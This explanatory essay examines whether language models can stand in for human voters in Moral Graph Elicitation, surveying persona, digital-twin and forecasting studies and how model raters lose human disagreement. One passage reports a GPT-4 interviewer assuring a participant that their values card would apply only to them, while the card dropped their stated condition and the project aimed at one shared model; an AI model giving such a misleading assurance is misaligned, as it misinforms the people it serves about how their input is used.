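# Language models as simulated raters of moral wisdom and their pull toward majority views

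## Judging which value is wiser, and why a model might be asked to do it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to write text by predicting what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants on such models adjust them further, mostly by preference training. People, usually a small group of paid workers, compare two answers and pick the better one, and the company shifts the model toward answers of that kind. Nobody records their reasons, so it is hard to tell afterwards which values went into the model.

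Some researchers want to collect judgments about the values directly. They describe a situation, show people two values, and ask whether someone who moved from one to the other became wiser. This question is a wisdom comparison, and with enough answers researchers can work out which values a group thinks wisest in which situations. A language model answers at once and costs very little, while people take time and expect payment, so it is tempting to use the model's answers in place of people's. A model used this way is a model rater.

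Model answers tend to cluster around whatever most people would say. This is harmless for many purposes, but it is a problem for wisdom comparisons, where a value that few people hold should win if other people can see that it is better. Researchers have studied this clustering mainly with opinion surveys and moral dilemmas and have hardly tested it on wisdom comparisons, so conclusions about them have to rely on those related cases.

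### The interview and the values card

Moral Graph Elicitation relies on judgments about which value is wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and tested it with 500 Americans. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion people use in choosing that is more than a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend checks whether it is open and whether it allows the closeness they want from the evening. Of these two criteria, only closeness is a value.

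Each participant begins by choosing one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One is from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, another is from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and the third is about what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant writes down what the assistant ought to consider, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviews them about it.

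People mostly open with rules or slogans, so the chatbot is instructed to ask about the values behind them. It can ask what the person pays attention to in similar choices, or what good thing a rule protects. If that fails, it asks for a story from the person's own life or about somebody they admire. From the answers it writes a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things the person attends to when choosing. Two people who both value honesty can end up with quite different cards, one listing doubts about the methods behind a claim and the other listing ways a listener might misread the words. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

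They also print one interview in full. The participant starts by calling abortion murder and telling the girl to do what Jesus would want. Six replies later there is a card, "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant accepts it for Christians but objects to it for anyone else, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would go against their own. The chatbot answers that the card concerns only this participant and would not guide conversations with everybody. The participant repeats the condition, the chatbot thanks them, and the interview ends. The printed card omits the condition. The chatbot's assurance also seems inconsistent with the purpose of the exercise. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, published a report on the same trial in October 2023, and that report, *OpenAI x DFT*, gives the goal as a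 single model for people of every group. One transcript proves little about the other interviews, but this one turned an unusual and firmly held view into a milder one before anyone had voted.

Before a new card joins the graph, software looks for existing cards with a similar list and prompts a language model to judge whether the new card and an old one express the same value. If the model judges that they do, the participant sees the old card and says how well it fits. Klingefjord and colleagues found that 95% felt the merged card represented them well.

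### The story, the vote and the arrow

The cards become the points of a network called the moral graph. Each arrow runs from one value to another that people judged wiser in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress.

Here, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if they no longer need the old value there once they have learned to choose by the new one. The new value might have clarified what mattered in the old one, or balanced it properly against other concerns. Moving to a different but equally good concern does not count. In the parenting case, participants agreed that a parent who went from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity is a better way to reach it. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

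The public could not be expected to apply that definition in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote stories to illustrate it. A prompt first groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For each pair, GPT-4 then states what both values are really about and what moving from one to the other clarified, works out how each item on the old card changes, and writes the result as a few first-person sentences. In the printed example, the narrator used to push through routines and felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, they read for hours without needing discipline and concluded that curiosity was the better motivation.

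Each participant reads three stories, which the software picks for closeness to the participant's own value, and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the arrow goes into the graph. The 2023 report describes a stricter rule. Voters there had a fourth option, which was to call the new value an unrelated or parallel concern. The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it ran the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Dissenters could therefore block an arrow, but this didn't rank their own value higher. Raters who agree too readily would almost never cause an arrow to be dropped.

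Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages by the links between them. A value ranks high when arrows lead to it from other values that rank high. They compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everybody for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of asking everybody to vote for a candidate. A vote that A is wiser than B also helps D if somebody else has judged D wiser than A.

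Following referrals only makes sense if somebody who puts D above A and A above B would also put D above B. The authors say this seems to hold over one step but needs more research. It is an open question for models too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), researchers set seven moral principles against one another and test whether a model's choices can be put in any order at all. They want this settled before anyone asks whether those choices match human ones. Their test materials are one-sentence violations of a principle, which are quite different from values cards.

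### Why not simply count votes

A simpler design would choose the most popular values by vote or find some average. Klingefjord and colleagues reject both for two reasons. First, values apply to particular contexts, and much apparent disagreement comes from people living different lives, such as one person alone in a city and another in a small town with a family of twelve. An average loses what people have learned in those different contexts. Second, people's values improve as they meet new situations, but an average captures them only as they are now. Averaging would therefore mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge." Klingefjord (2024) made the same case in a July talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*

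They also object that voting cannot make use of expertise. The usual remedy is to choose experts beforehand or give them more weight, but then people whose expertise has gone unrecognised are not heard. A moral graph should let these people's values rise without anyone naming them as experts.

The method still relies on majorities, because every arrow is the result of a vote and PageRank uses only the arrows that passed. But it changes the question voters answer and what they know when they answer it. Participants read the reasoning for a move from one value to another and judge whether the move was a gain. A majority can therefore endorse a value that hardly any of its members started with, though whether it does depends heavily on the story they read about the move.

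### The trial

The 500 participants were recruited through the website Prolific and matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle, which the authors ignored when ranking. They left out about 4% of comparisons as unresolved conflicts. The 2023 report gives different totals, with 71 arrows that had enough votes to consider, 2 of which were dropped because of disagreement. Either a looser majority rule or a lower minimum number of votes would explain the gap.

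Afterwards each participant saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. Of those asked, 89% agreed that their value's position was fair, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants. These are good numbers for questions about abortion and January 6th, but they measure how people felt about the procedure before anyone had used a model tuned on the result. The 2023 report acknowledges that satisfaction would probably drop once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

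The arrows rest on few votes. The 500 people judged three stories each, which makes 1,500 judgments. That is at most 15 votes per arrow on average, of which 8 would be a majority. The actual average is lower because some judgments went to pairs that never became arrows.

### Informed Autonomy

The claim that expertise rises without anyone selecting the experts has been tested once, on the abortion question. The authors used relevant life experience as a proxy for expertise. They ran a prompt over the interview transcripts to find participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. This identified 60 conversations, which together had produced 20 different values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22%).

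They then tracked that value's rank among all the values in two ways as the votes came in. As the theory predicts, the two rankings moved in opposite directions. The value climbed toward the top by PageRank, which uses participants' comparisons between values, as arrows from more participants entered the count. It slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes, which record the same participants' simple approvals.

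The graph is also very little evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that expert values often rise to the top, but they plot only one value on one topic in one run of the process. The other 47 or so conversations were spread over 19 values, two or three apiece, and they show no curves for those. They also don't give Informed Autonomy's share among participants who had not considered an abortion, so it is unclear whether the value was rare in that group or only slightly less common than among those who had. Nothing outside the graph confirms that Informed Autonomy is the wiser value. Having considered an abortion is a reasonable proxy for knowing something about the choice, but those who had considered one also disagreed among themselves.

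### What models already did, and why they might do the voting

Language models did a good deal of the work in this trial.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Interviewing participants | GPT-4 |
| Wording the values card | GPT-4, with the participant's approval |
| Merging duplicate cards | software and a language model, with the participant's approval |
| Naming the contexts | a language model |
| Choosing which values to compare | a language model |
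| Writing the story of the move | GPT-4 |
| Judging whether the person became wiser | participants |
| Drawing arrows and ranking values | fixed rules |

The wisdom comparison was the only step done entirely by people. The authors warn that GPT-4 could still influence it, because the stories depend on the model's judgments of plausibility and a convincing story might sway voters either way. They left measuring this effect to later work and suggested replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' own conversations. One could measure it by writing an equally persuasive story for the reverse change in values and counting how many voters accept that too.

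A reader who replied to the announcement, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, thought the method works because a model trained on ordinary human text fills in everything the cards leave out. In this view, the format of the cards only determines where written deliberation stops and the model's unwritten common sense takes over. The reader also asked how sensible changes to the process would affect the results.

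The first reason to have a model cast the votes as well is cost. Each participant took about 15 minutes and used some 35,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The institute wanted to go from 3 cases to 100, with participants from around the world, and estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. At the trial's ratio of people to cases, 100 cases would need nearly 17,000 participants at about $3 each, so the institute presumably planned on fewer people per case. The 85 values also make 3,570 possible pairs, and a pair may need judging in several contexts. Most of those pairs are not worth comparing, but human voters who see three stories each will never get through many of them. A model could judge them all in an afternoon.

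The saving comes mainly from covering more pairs. The authors do not break down the 15 minutes, but an interview like the printed one, in which the participant writes ten messages, must take longer than three short stories. A model that only voted would therefore save participants little time.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that an AI system much more capable than people could add its own values and arrows to a moral graph, and that people could check them. Their evidence is that participants were able to assess moves between values that they had never made themselves, and mostly endorsed values that others had placed above their own. The 2023 report requires that the reasoning behind a new arrow be hard to fake, that people still be able to follow it, and that a long series of sound steps not lead to a biased or bizarre result. The 2024 paper allows weaker AI systems to do the checking,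 so long as people can evaluate those systems in turn. These checkers would in effect be model raters, and the Meaning Alignment Institute has listed a project to build them as awaiting funding.

Edelman and Klingefjord returned to the subject with a larger group in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They imagine AI representatives that use moral graphs to work out what a population would accept in a new situation, without polling it each time. They are wary of a cruder system that guesses from people's past preferences, because it would be accountable to nobody and would treat those preferences as fixed. They call their general approach "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question whether Moral Graph Elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations.

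The 2024 paper discusses telling a model to judge its own answers by a word like "wise" and relying on the model's implicit sense of what the word means. It says this could work, but nobody would then know what the model's values were, or be sure they were the best ones rather than "average values, or values unfairly biased by its training set". This is also a strong objection to model voting. A model asked which of two values is wiser relies on the same implicit sense, because the cards and stories narrow the question but don't settle which value is wiser.

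### What the institute made synthetic

The institute has taken some steps toward building a moral graph without participants. Its project list includes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for tuning an open model, marked as funded and in progress. On the grant page, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a plan to generate data according to the same theories of moral learning, tune a model on the data, and have crowd workers evaluate it. The page records $5,550 in donations and names one risk, that a moral graph might have to be larger than expected before it improves on existing methods. Neither the project list nor the page's final report gives results. According to the report, other sources completed the funding, and updates will appear on the institute's blog.

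In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct tuned on synthetic conversations. To make these conversations, the developers collected and generated questions of three kinds: harmful, heavy and exploratory. They then used a chain of prompts to have a model reason about the situation of the person asking and pick out what deserved attention in it. The model wrote an answer based on those considerations, marking which parts came from which.

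None of these steps compares the wisdom of values, and the developers mention no moral graph and no vote, by people or models, on which of two values is wiser. WiseLLama-8B therefore shows that values-laden training data can be produced without participants, but not whether a model can judge values in their place. The closest thing to a model casting wisdom votes is a small tool in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Wise AI* code, which has a model decide which of two responses to a moral situation is wiser. The tool judges responses, while the graph needs judgments of values, and the institute gives no figure for how often the model's verdicts agree with people's.

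The Meaning Alignment Institute has remained interested in structured values. In February 2026, its post *Model Integrity and Character* praised the document in which Anthropic describes the character of its model Claude, but criticized it for having no formal account of how values relate or how they should be revised. The post proposes structured representations of value as the remedy and does not report on a synthetic graph.

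### Popular values and wise ones

The Meaning Alignment Institute describes wisdom in two slightly different ways. It says that wisdom is spread through the population, and that people whose lives have forced them to grapple with unusual situations have the wisest values for those situations. *Our Tech*, also from the institute, describes the graph as a map of the values that a community thinks are wisest. The trial connects the two descriptions through the hope that a community will recognise what its experienced members know once it sees the reasons.

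The value people judge wiser may not be the most popular one. Suppose we ask 100 people how to treat a grieving friend. Seventy say to cheer the friend up, and 5, all widowed, say to keep the friend company without trying to fix anything. Cheering up would win a vote. But when all 100 read about a woman who used to cheer up her grieving friends and later learned to sit with them, 60 say she became wiser. The arrow therefore points to the value that only 5 people proposed. Their judgment was a minority insight, meaning one that few people hold but others would endorse on learning what those few know. This is a working definition, and nobody can measure such insight directly. A rare view is not always a minority insight. If another participant thinks the bereaved should simply get over it, and only 8 of the 100 say that someone who came to that view became wiser, the view is just unusual. Agreement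 with a story also doesn't always show learning, since some of the 60 may just have liked the story.

In this example, a model rater has to predict the 60, while ordinary surveys record the 70. The model could describe present opinion perfectly and still draw the arrow the wrong way. In a fully synthetic graph, the model also supplies the values, so it would have to think of the widows' answer itself. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that, on everyday moral dilemmas, the ten values models cited most made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, against 35.2% for people's top ten. A value that only 5 people in 100 would offer is the kind most likely to be missing from such a short list, and raters can't judge a value wiser if it isn't in the graph.

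## Four ways to use a model as a rater

A model can take a voter's place in several ways, and each produces a different kind of answer. Two values from the abortion question illustrate the differences. "Religious Adherence" is the card from the printed interview. "Faith-anchored personal growth" is the value that Klingefjord and colleagues report as the winner in the religious part of the graph. Under this value, the chatbot should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

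A story about moving from one value to the other might read like this:

> A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks a chatbot for advice. I used to think it should help her follow the teachings of her religion. Then a friend told me about her own struggles with faith, and I realised that what I cared about was the girl's bond with God, which she has to work out in her own conscience. Now I want the chatbot to help her do that.

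The same story can go into four different prompts.

| Procedure | What the prompt adds to the story | Output | What the output is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own verdict | "Did this person become wiser? Answer yes, no or not sure." | One answer | How this model judges the move when asked in these words |
| Personas | "You are a 58-year-old Baptist woman from Alabama who votes Republican", then the same question, repeated with hundreds of other descriptions | The share of yes answers | How a population would answer |
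| Digital twin | The transcript of one participant's interview, then "Answer the question as this person would" | One answer for each real person | How that person would answer |
| Forecast | "If 100 American adults read this, how many would say yes, how many no and how many not sure?" | Three numbers | How a population would answer |

Asking for the model's own verdict takes the least work, and the result is easy to misread. Someone could run the prompt 500 times and report that 90% of "voters" saw a gain in wisdom. But those 500 answers come from one rater, so they only measure how consistent it is. The other procedures try to estimate people's answers, so researchers can check the estimates by asking people.

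### Personas and the first silicon samples

The persona method comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) wrote short first-person backstories from the recorded traits of real survey participants and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue the text with an answer. They called the resulting answers a silicon sample. They argue that a model's bias is fine-grained and follows demographic lines, so the right backstory can bring out the answers of a particular group. Critics at the time often treated the bias as one slant that ran through everything a model wrote.

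Argyle and colleagues called how well a model does this algorithmic fidelity, and proposed four tests of it. A model passes the "social science Turing test" if readers cannot tell its answers from human ones. It shows backward continuity if readers can work out the backstory's traits from its answers, and forward continuity if its answers follow naturally from the backstory in content and tone. It shows pattern correspondence if the links between traits, ideas and behaviour in the generated data match those in human data.

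Only pattern correspondence is much evidence of how real people would vote. A Baptist persona that rejects the story in a pious tone would meet the other three criteria, whatever real Baptists think of the story. Backward continuity even favours stereotypes, because an answer that reveals the speaker's religion is usually typical of that religion.

The early results on voting were strong. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, report a correlation above 0.90 between Argyle's simulated answers and the real ones, though they note that the method is meant to match groups and may not match individuals. In their own experiment, they used GPT-3.5 and drew each persona's traits at random from the overall distributions in an American election survey, so no persona corresponded to a real respondent. Across ten runs, the personas gave Joe Biden between 56.6% and 58.0% of the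 2020 vote, compared with 58.9% among the survey's actual respondents. Personas copied from the real respondents did slightly worse, at 55.6%. The model's training text probably included the election result, and the match was much weaker on other topics, such as gender roles and racial diversity.

A silicon sample can get the total right while getting many individuals wrong. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes this point about the field as a whole, and *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) gives a good example. It was published by Verasight, a polling firm that sells surveys of humans and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The study built personas of 1,500 people who had answered a Verasight survey. Simulated approval of President Trump was about four points off, but the model turned about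 20% of the people who disapproved of him into approvers. On a less familiar question, about whether to limit local zoning rules, it put the wrong side in the lead.

They later built a more elaborate version with GPT-5.4, adding political attitudes to each persona and asking the model for the probability of each answer. Its average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points. The error was only 1.8 points on which party people would back for Congress, but 12.8 on whether they had heard of recent events in Venezuela. Going from 500 personas to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The wisdom comparison is more like the Venezuela question than the Congress one, because pollsters have never asked it and party loyalty doesn't determine the answer.

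The choice of traits matters too. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a comparison of countries' simulated and real average answers to a large European survey. The median correlation was -0.03 without a country label in the prompt and 0.52 with one. Simulated answers to the faith story would probably depend heavily on whether the persona mentions religion, and researchers have to decide whether to include it before they know which traits matter.

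### Twins built from interviews and records

A digital twin is meant to answer as one particular person, so it needs more information than that person's age, religion and party. The best-known twins come from Park and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. Each twin then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour.

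The headline result was 85% accuracy, but that is a normalized figure. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later. They then divided the twin's rate of agreement with the person by the person's rate of agreement with themselves:

normalized accuracy = (share of answers where twin and person agree) / (share where the person agrees with their own earlier answer)

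In a later check, 200 of the participants repeated 80% of their answers. If that rate holds for the full group, the interview-based twins' normalized score of 85% means they matched about 68% of answers outright. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) compares that 85% with a normalized score of about 70% for twins given only demographic traits, so the interview added about 15 points.

Park and colleagues also ran their twins twice, using the more recent model Claude Opus 5.5, and the twins answered far more consistently than the people they simulated.

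| Test | Twin agrees with its first run | Person agrees with their first answer |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 96% | 80% |
| Big Five personality questions | 92% | 58% |
| Choices in economic games | 89% | 53% |

A twin that answers consistently can still be wrong, and asking it again will mostly return the same mistake. The right-hand column also matters for wisdom comparisons, but nobody can calculate a normalized score for them yet because participants in the moral graph trial judged each story only once. If people's answers about stories are as changeable as their choices in economic games, even a perfect twin would often disagree with what the person it models says on a given day.

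Two-hour interviews are expensive, so others have built twins from existing data. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used records from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which questions the same households year after year. On questions withheld from the twins, the best ones reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 with the real answers. Accuracy alone can overstate how well a twin predicts individuals when most people agree. If 80 people in 100 give the same answer, a twin that always gives it is right 80% of the time without identifying any of the 20 who answer differently.

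Kinzinger and Hartmann also gave the model either a written summary of a person or the raw list of that person's past answers. With all the available data, the raw answers gave higher accuracy for every model they tried. A values card is a summary too, and the "Religious Adherence" card leaves out its author's main condition, so a twin of that participant should get the whole interview.

Even with the interview, the twin's vote on the faith story would be a guess. The participant opposes abortion and trusts the Bible for guidance in almost any circumstance, which suggests a no. But they also remember a pregnancy scare at college, when they would have chosen an abortion, and say they have since "matured in my faith". Someone who describes their own life as growth in faith might well recognise the growth in the story. A persona based only on the participant's age, religion and party would include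 none of these details.

### Filling in citizens' votes

Some researchers want to use simulated answers in real collective decisions. Augmented democracy is the idea that software agents could vote on individual policies for citizens who have no time to study them all. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), tests this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a public website, 267 people had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro.

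Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, then had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always back their own side's candidate. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the bundle rule can't predict. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

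The thesis calls these agents digital twins, but the models had only demographic traits for each person in the test half. They were personas run on a model that had learned from other people's votes on the same proposals. These simulated voters seem to have helped a lot. Real choices from 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in how often each proposal won across the full group. Adding a model's predicted choices for about 50 more people raised that to about 75%.

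A moral graph has the same shortage of votes. Researchers could adjust a model on the judgments from the American trial, about a sixth as many as in Brazil, and have it predict the missing judgments. The Brazilian result is encouraging about how much a few real votes can do, but the model there predicted how often each proposal won, which measures popularity. Predicting how people react to a reason they have just read may be harder, and the thesis doesn't test that.

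### How the prompt changes the answer

Anyone building a silicon sample has to make choices that the survey doesn't dictate. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) studies four: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how many demographic details to include, and how to collect answers on a scale. Even three options for each would give 81 ways to simulate the same people.

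Even the meaning of "average" can change with the wording. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men rate a claim 2 out of 6 and women rate it 4, the average must fall between them, but the models often put it outside that range. The researchers tried four wordings on each of four divisive topics with six models. The average fell between the two groups often enough to meet an 80% standard in only 12 of the 96 combinations. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, so current ones may do better, but a prompt that asks how "people" would judge the faith story still leaves unclear which people the model's answer represents.

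Most researchers ask the model one question at a time, partly so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, compared this with asking everything at once. They had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics as each of 2,012 real Singaporeans, using personas built from 14 traits. Asking everything at once cut the cost from about $604 to $302 and was slightly more accurate on average. With either method, the personas' answers exactly matched those of the real people only about 40% of the time, and varied less.

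The choice could matter more on single questions. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a ten-point scale, real respondents gave 3.38, while the personas gave 5.05 when asked the questions in small batches and 4.20 when asked them all together. Asking everything together has another drawback for a moral graph. A model that can see its earlier votes may keep later ones consistent with them, which would make the graph look more orderly than one built from independent votes.

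The order of options within a question also matters, so Gudiño-Rosero gave the models each pair of Brazilian proposals in both orders. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a larger scale, with 35 configurations (a model together with its fixed settings) and 5,144 situations involving values. Swapping the two options changed some choices in all 18 configurations with enough usable data. The configuration that leaned most towards the first option chose it about 66% of the time, and the one that leaned most towards the second chose it about 61% of the time.

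STONIC mainly tested whether models' choices match their approval ratings. Each model first rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, and later had to choose one from each pair of them. The typical model with usable data chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties in the ratings as half. Ten of the 35 configurations passed all the checks for a reliable link between rating and choice. Seven failed at least one check, and the other 18 gave too few usable answers to tell whether their ratings and choices agree.

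One case shows how wide the gap can be. GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. In direct comparisons, a different response won all eight times. When the model wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

The moral graph trial used something close to the isolated rating, since voters never chose between the two values directly. A model could say yes to both the faith story and an equally moving story about someone who gives up private conscience for religious teaching, but it could pick only one if it had to choose between "Religious Adherence" and "Faith-anchored personal growth". It makes sense to ask a model rater both kinds of question, with the options in both orders, and to leave out any arrow on which the answers conflict.

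In STONIC, Chetvergov and colleagues also had each model choose between its own earlier answer and alternatives written for the study. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from -1 (always the alternative) to 1 (always its own). The study didn't test stories about values, but if one model writes the faith story and then votes on it, the same preference could push it towards yes, so a different model should vote.

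### A verdict and a forecast

A model's own verdict and its forecast of other people's verdicts can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a model judges that the person in the faith story became wiser, but predicts that only 40 of 100 Americans would agree. Researchers can test the forecast by showing the story to 100 Americans and counting how many agree, but they can't test the verdict this way unless they assume that the majority is right about wisdom.

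An arrow in the moral graph records a majority's verdict, so a model that stands in for the voters has to predict that verdict. If the model's own verdict decides the arrow, the graph will look the same but record one model's judgment, and participants would have little reason to accept the result as theirs. The model's own verdict is more useful for proposing new arrows that people then check, which is the role Klingefjord and colleagues suggest for very capable AI.

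Personas and twins can also produce a forecast, by adding up simulated votes, but asking a model for the forecast directly seems to work at least as well. According to a Stanford news article (2025), Meister and her colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns internally to each option were not very similar to human answers. Asking it to describe the likely distribution, or to simulate 30 people's answers, gave more human-like variation. Morris and colleagues also reduced their error by having a model research each question and estimate the national result, then moving their personas' answers halfway towards that estimate. This helped most on hard questions about recent events.

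The model has to forecast how people will answer after reading the story. Models are trained on a great deal of text about what Americans think of abortion, so they may predict the usual answers and miss any change of mind the story causes. Researchers could check for this by asking for one forecast with the story and another with only the two values, then comparing each with answers from people shown the same material.

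A single national forecast also doesn't show who disagrees. If people who had considered having an abortion judged the faith story differently from everyone else, the national forecast would barely change, because they are few. To detect the difference, researchers would need a separate forecast for that group, or twins built from interviews in which people talk about that experience.

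## How much human disagreement model raters lose

Personas and twins take more work than a single forecast, and they are only worth it if they disagree with one another about as much as people do. In most tests they disagree far less, which researchers call homogenization. Their answers usually cluster around the modal view, the most common answer in a group, which less than half the group may hold. The studies that measure this loss use surveys and moral dilemmas, not wisdom comparisons.

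### Three measures and a small example

Suppose ten people rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and a model then answers as each of them.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Persona | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Both rows average exactly 5, so a pollster who used the personas would publish the right average. But the people's ratings range from 1 to 9, while the personas' range only from 4 to 6.

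Retained spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers (how far they typically lie from their average) divided by that of the human answers. Here the standard deviation is 3.0 for the people and 0.63 for the personas, so the retained spread is 21%.

Entropy measures how evenly answers fall across the options. If *p_i* is the share of the group that gives answer *i*, then

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

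Entropy is zero when everybody gives the same answer. It is 2.72 for the people's answers and 1.37 for the personas'. Some researchers divide entropy by its highest possible value so that it always lies between 0 and 1.

Overlap is the share of people whose persona gives exactly their answer. Only E and F match, so it is 20%.

A model can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the personas gave the same ten ratings as the people but attached them to the wrong individuals, retained spread would be 100% and the entropies would be equal, but overlap could be zero. A model that always gives the majority's answer has no spread, but its overlap can be high because it matches most people.

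Raters in a wisdom comparison vote yes, no or not sure. These answers have no natural distance between them, so entropy measures disagreement among raters better than standard deviation does. A 60-40 split between yes and no has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a 95-5 split has 0.29 bits.

### The same average with a quarter of the spread

Lam and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.4 with 2,012 Singaporeans shows the same pattern as the small example, but in real data. The Singaporeans had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on beliefs, between 2017 and 2022. Of the 27 questions, 19 asked how justifiable something is on a ten-point scale, and eight asked about the effects of immigration. The model answered 30 times for each person with its randomness setting at 1.0, which gave 60,360 simulated respondents for each way of asking.

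The personas' answers varied less than the people's on every question. On average, the personas kept 24% of the human spread when the model got the questions in small batches and 23% when it got them all at once. The average for the 19 moral questions alone was about 22%. The table shows the small-batch results for some of these moral questions.

| How justifiable is... | People's average | Personas' average | People's standard deviation | Personas' standard deviation | Retained spread |
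|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 70% |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 43% |
| Abortion | 3.22 | 3.80 | 2.70 | 1.09 | 40% |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.18 | 37% |
| The death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Terrorism | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.00 | 0% |

Euthanasia is the clearest case of similar averages hiding a loss of disagreement. The personas' average rating was about a quarter of a point from the people's, but the spread of the personas' ratings was little more than a third of the spread among people.

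The personas gave 60,360 answers to the seven moral questions on benefits fraud, theft, bribery, wife-beating, violence against other people, terrorism and political violence, and every answer was "never justifiable". For terrorism this probably loses very little disagreement, since few people chose anything else and some of those may have misread the scale. More is lost for benefits fraud, where the Singaporeans' average of 2.51 implies that at least a sixth of them answered above 1 ("never justifiable"), while no persona did.

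Homosexuality was the exception, with 70% of the spread retained in small batches and 66% all at once. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model treats it as the one moral question on which Singapore is really divided. But the personas were also considerably more accepting than the people, so their answers varied around the wrong average. They were more permissive on divorce too, averaging 6.02 or 6.24 against the people's 4.14, and there they kept less than half the spread.

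The overlap of about 40% between personas and people looks worse because some of it must come from questions on topics like terrorism, where most people and every persona say "never".

### Near-unanimous groups

Personas could also vary across a country while everybody within each group answers alike. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested this with two questions about when the law should permit abortion and what to do about unauthorized immigrants. The questions came from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters. They sorted the 6,475 respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer as a member of each group.

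They didn't collect repeated answers. They took the probability that the model gave each option, which shows directly how the answers would split. Their measure was the variation ratio:

variation ratio = 1 − (share of the group giving its most common answer)

A ratio below 0.05 means that more than 95% of a group agree. On abortion, 40% of the survey groups had a ratio that low, compared with 80% for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. The two smaller Llama models, at 40% and 30%, were about the same as the survey on this measure, though their ratios were still lower than the survey's overall. On immigration, 30% of the survey groups were nearly unanimous, compared with almost all of the groups for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

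The comparison probably understates how much disagreement the models lose. With 6,475 people in 395 groups, the average group has about 16 members, and many must have far fewer. A group of one is always unanimous, so larger human samples would show more disagreement within these groups and widen the gap between people and models.

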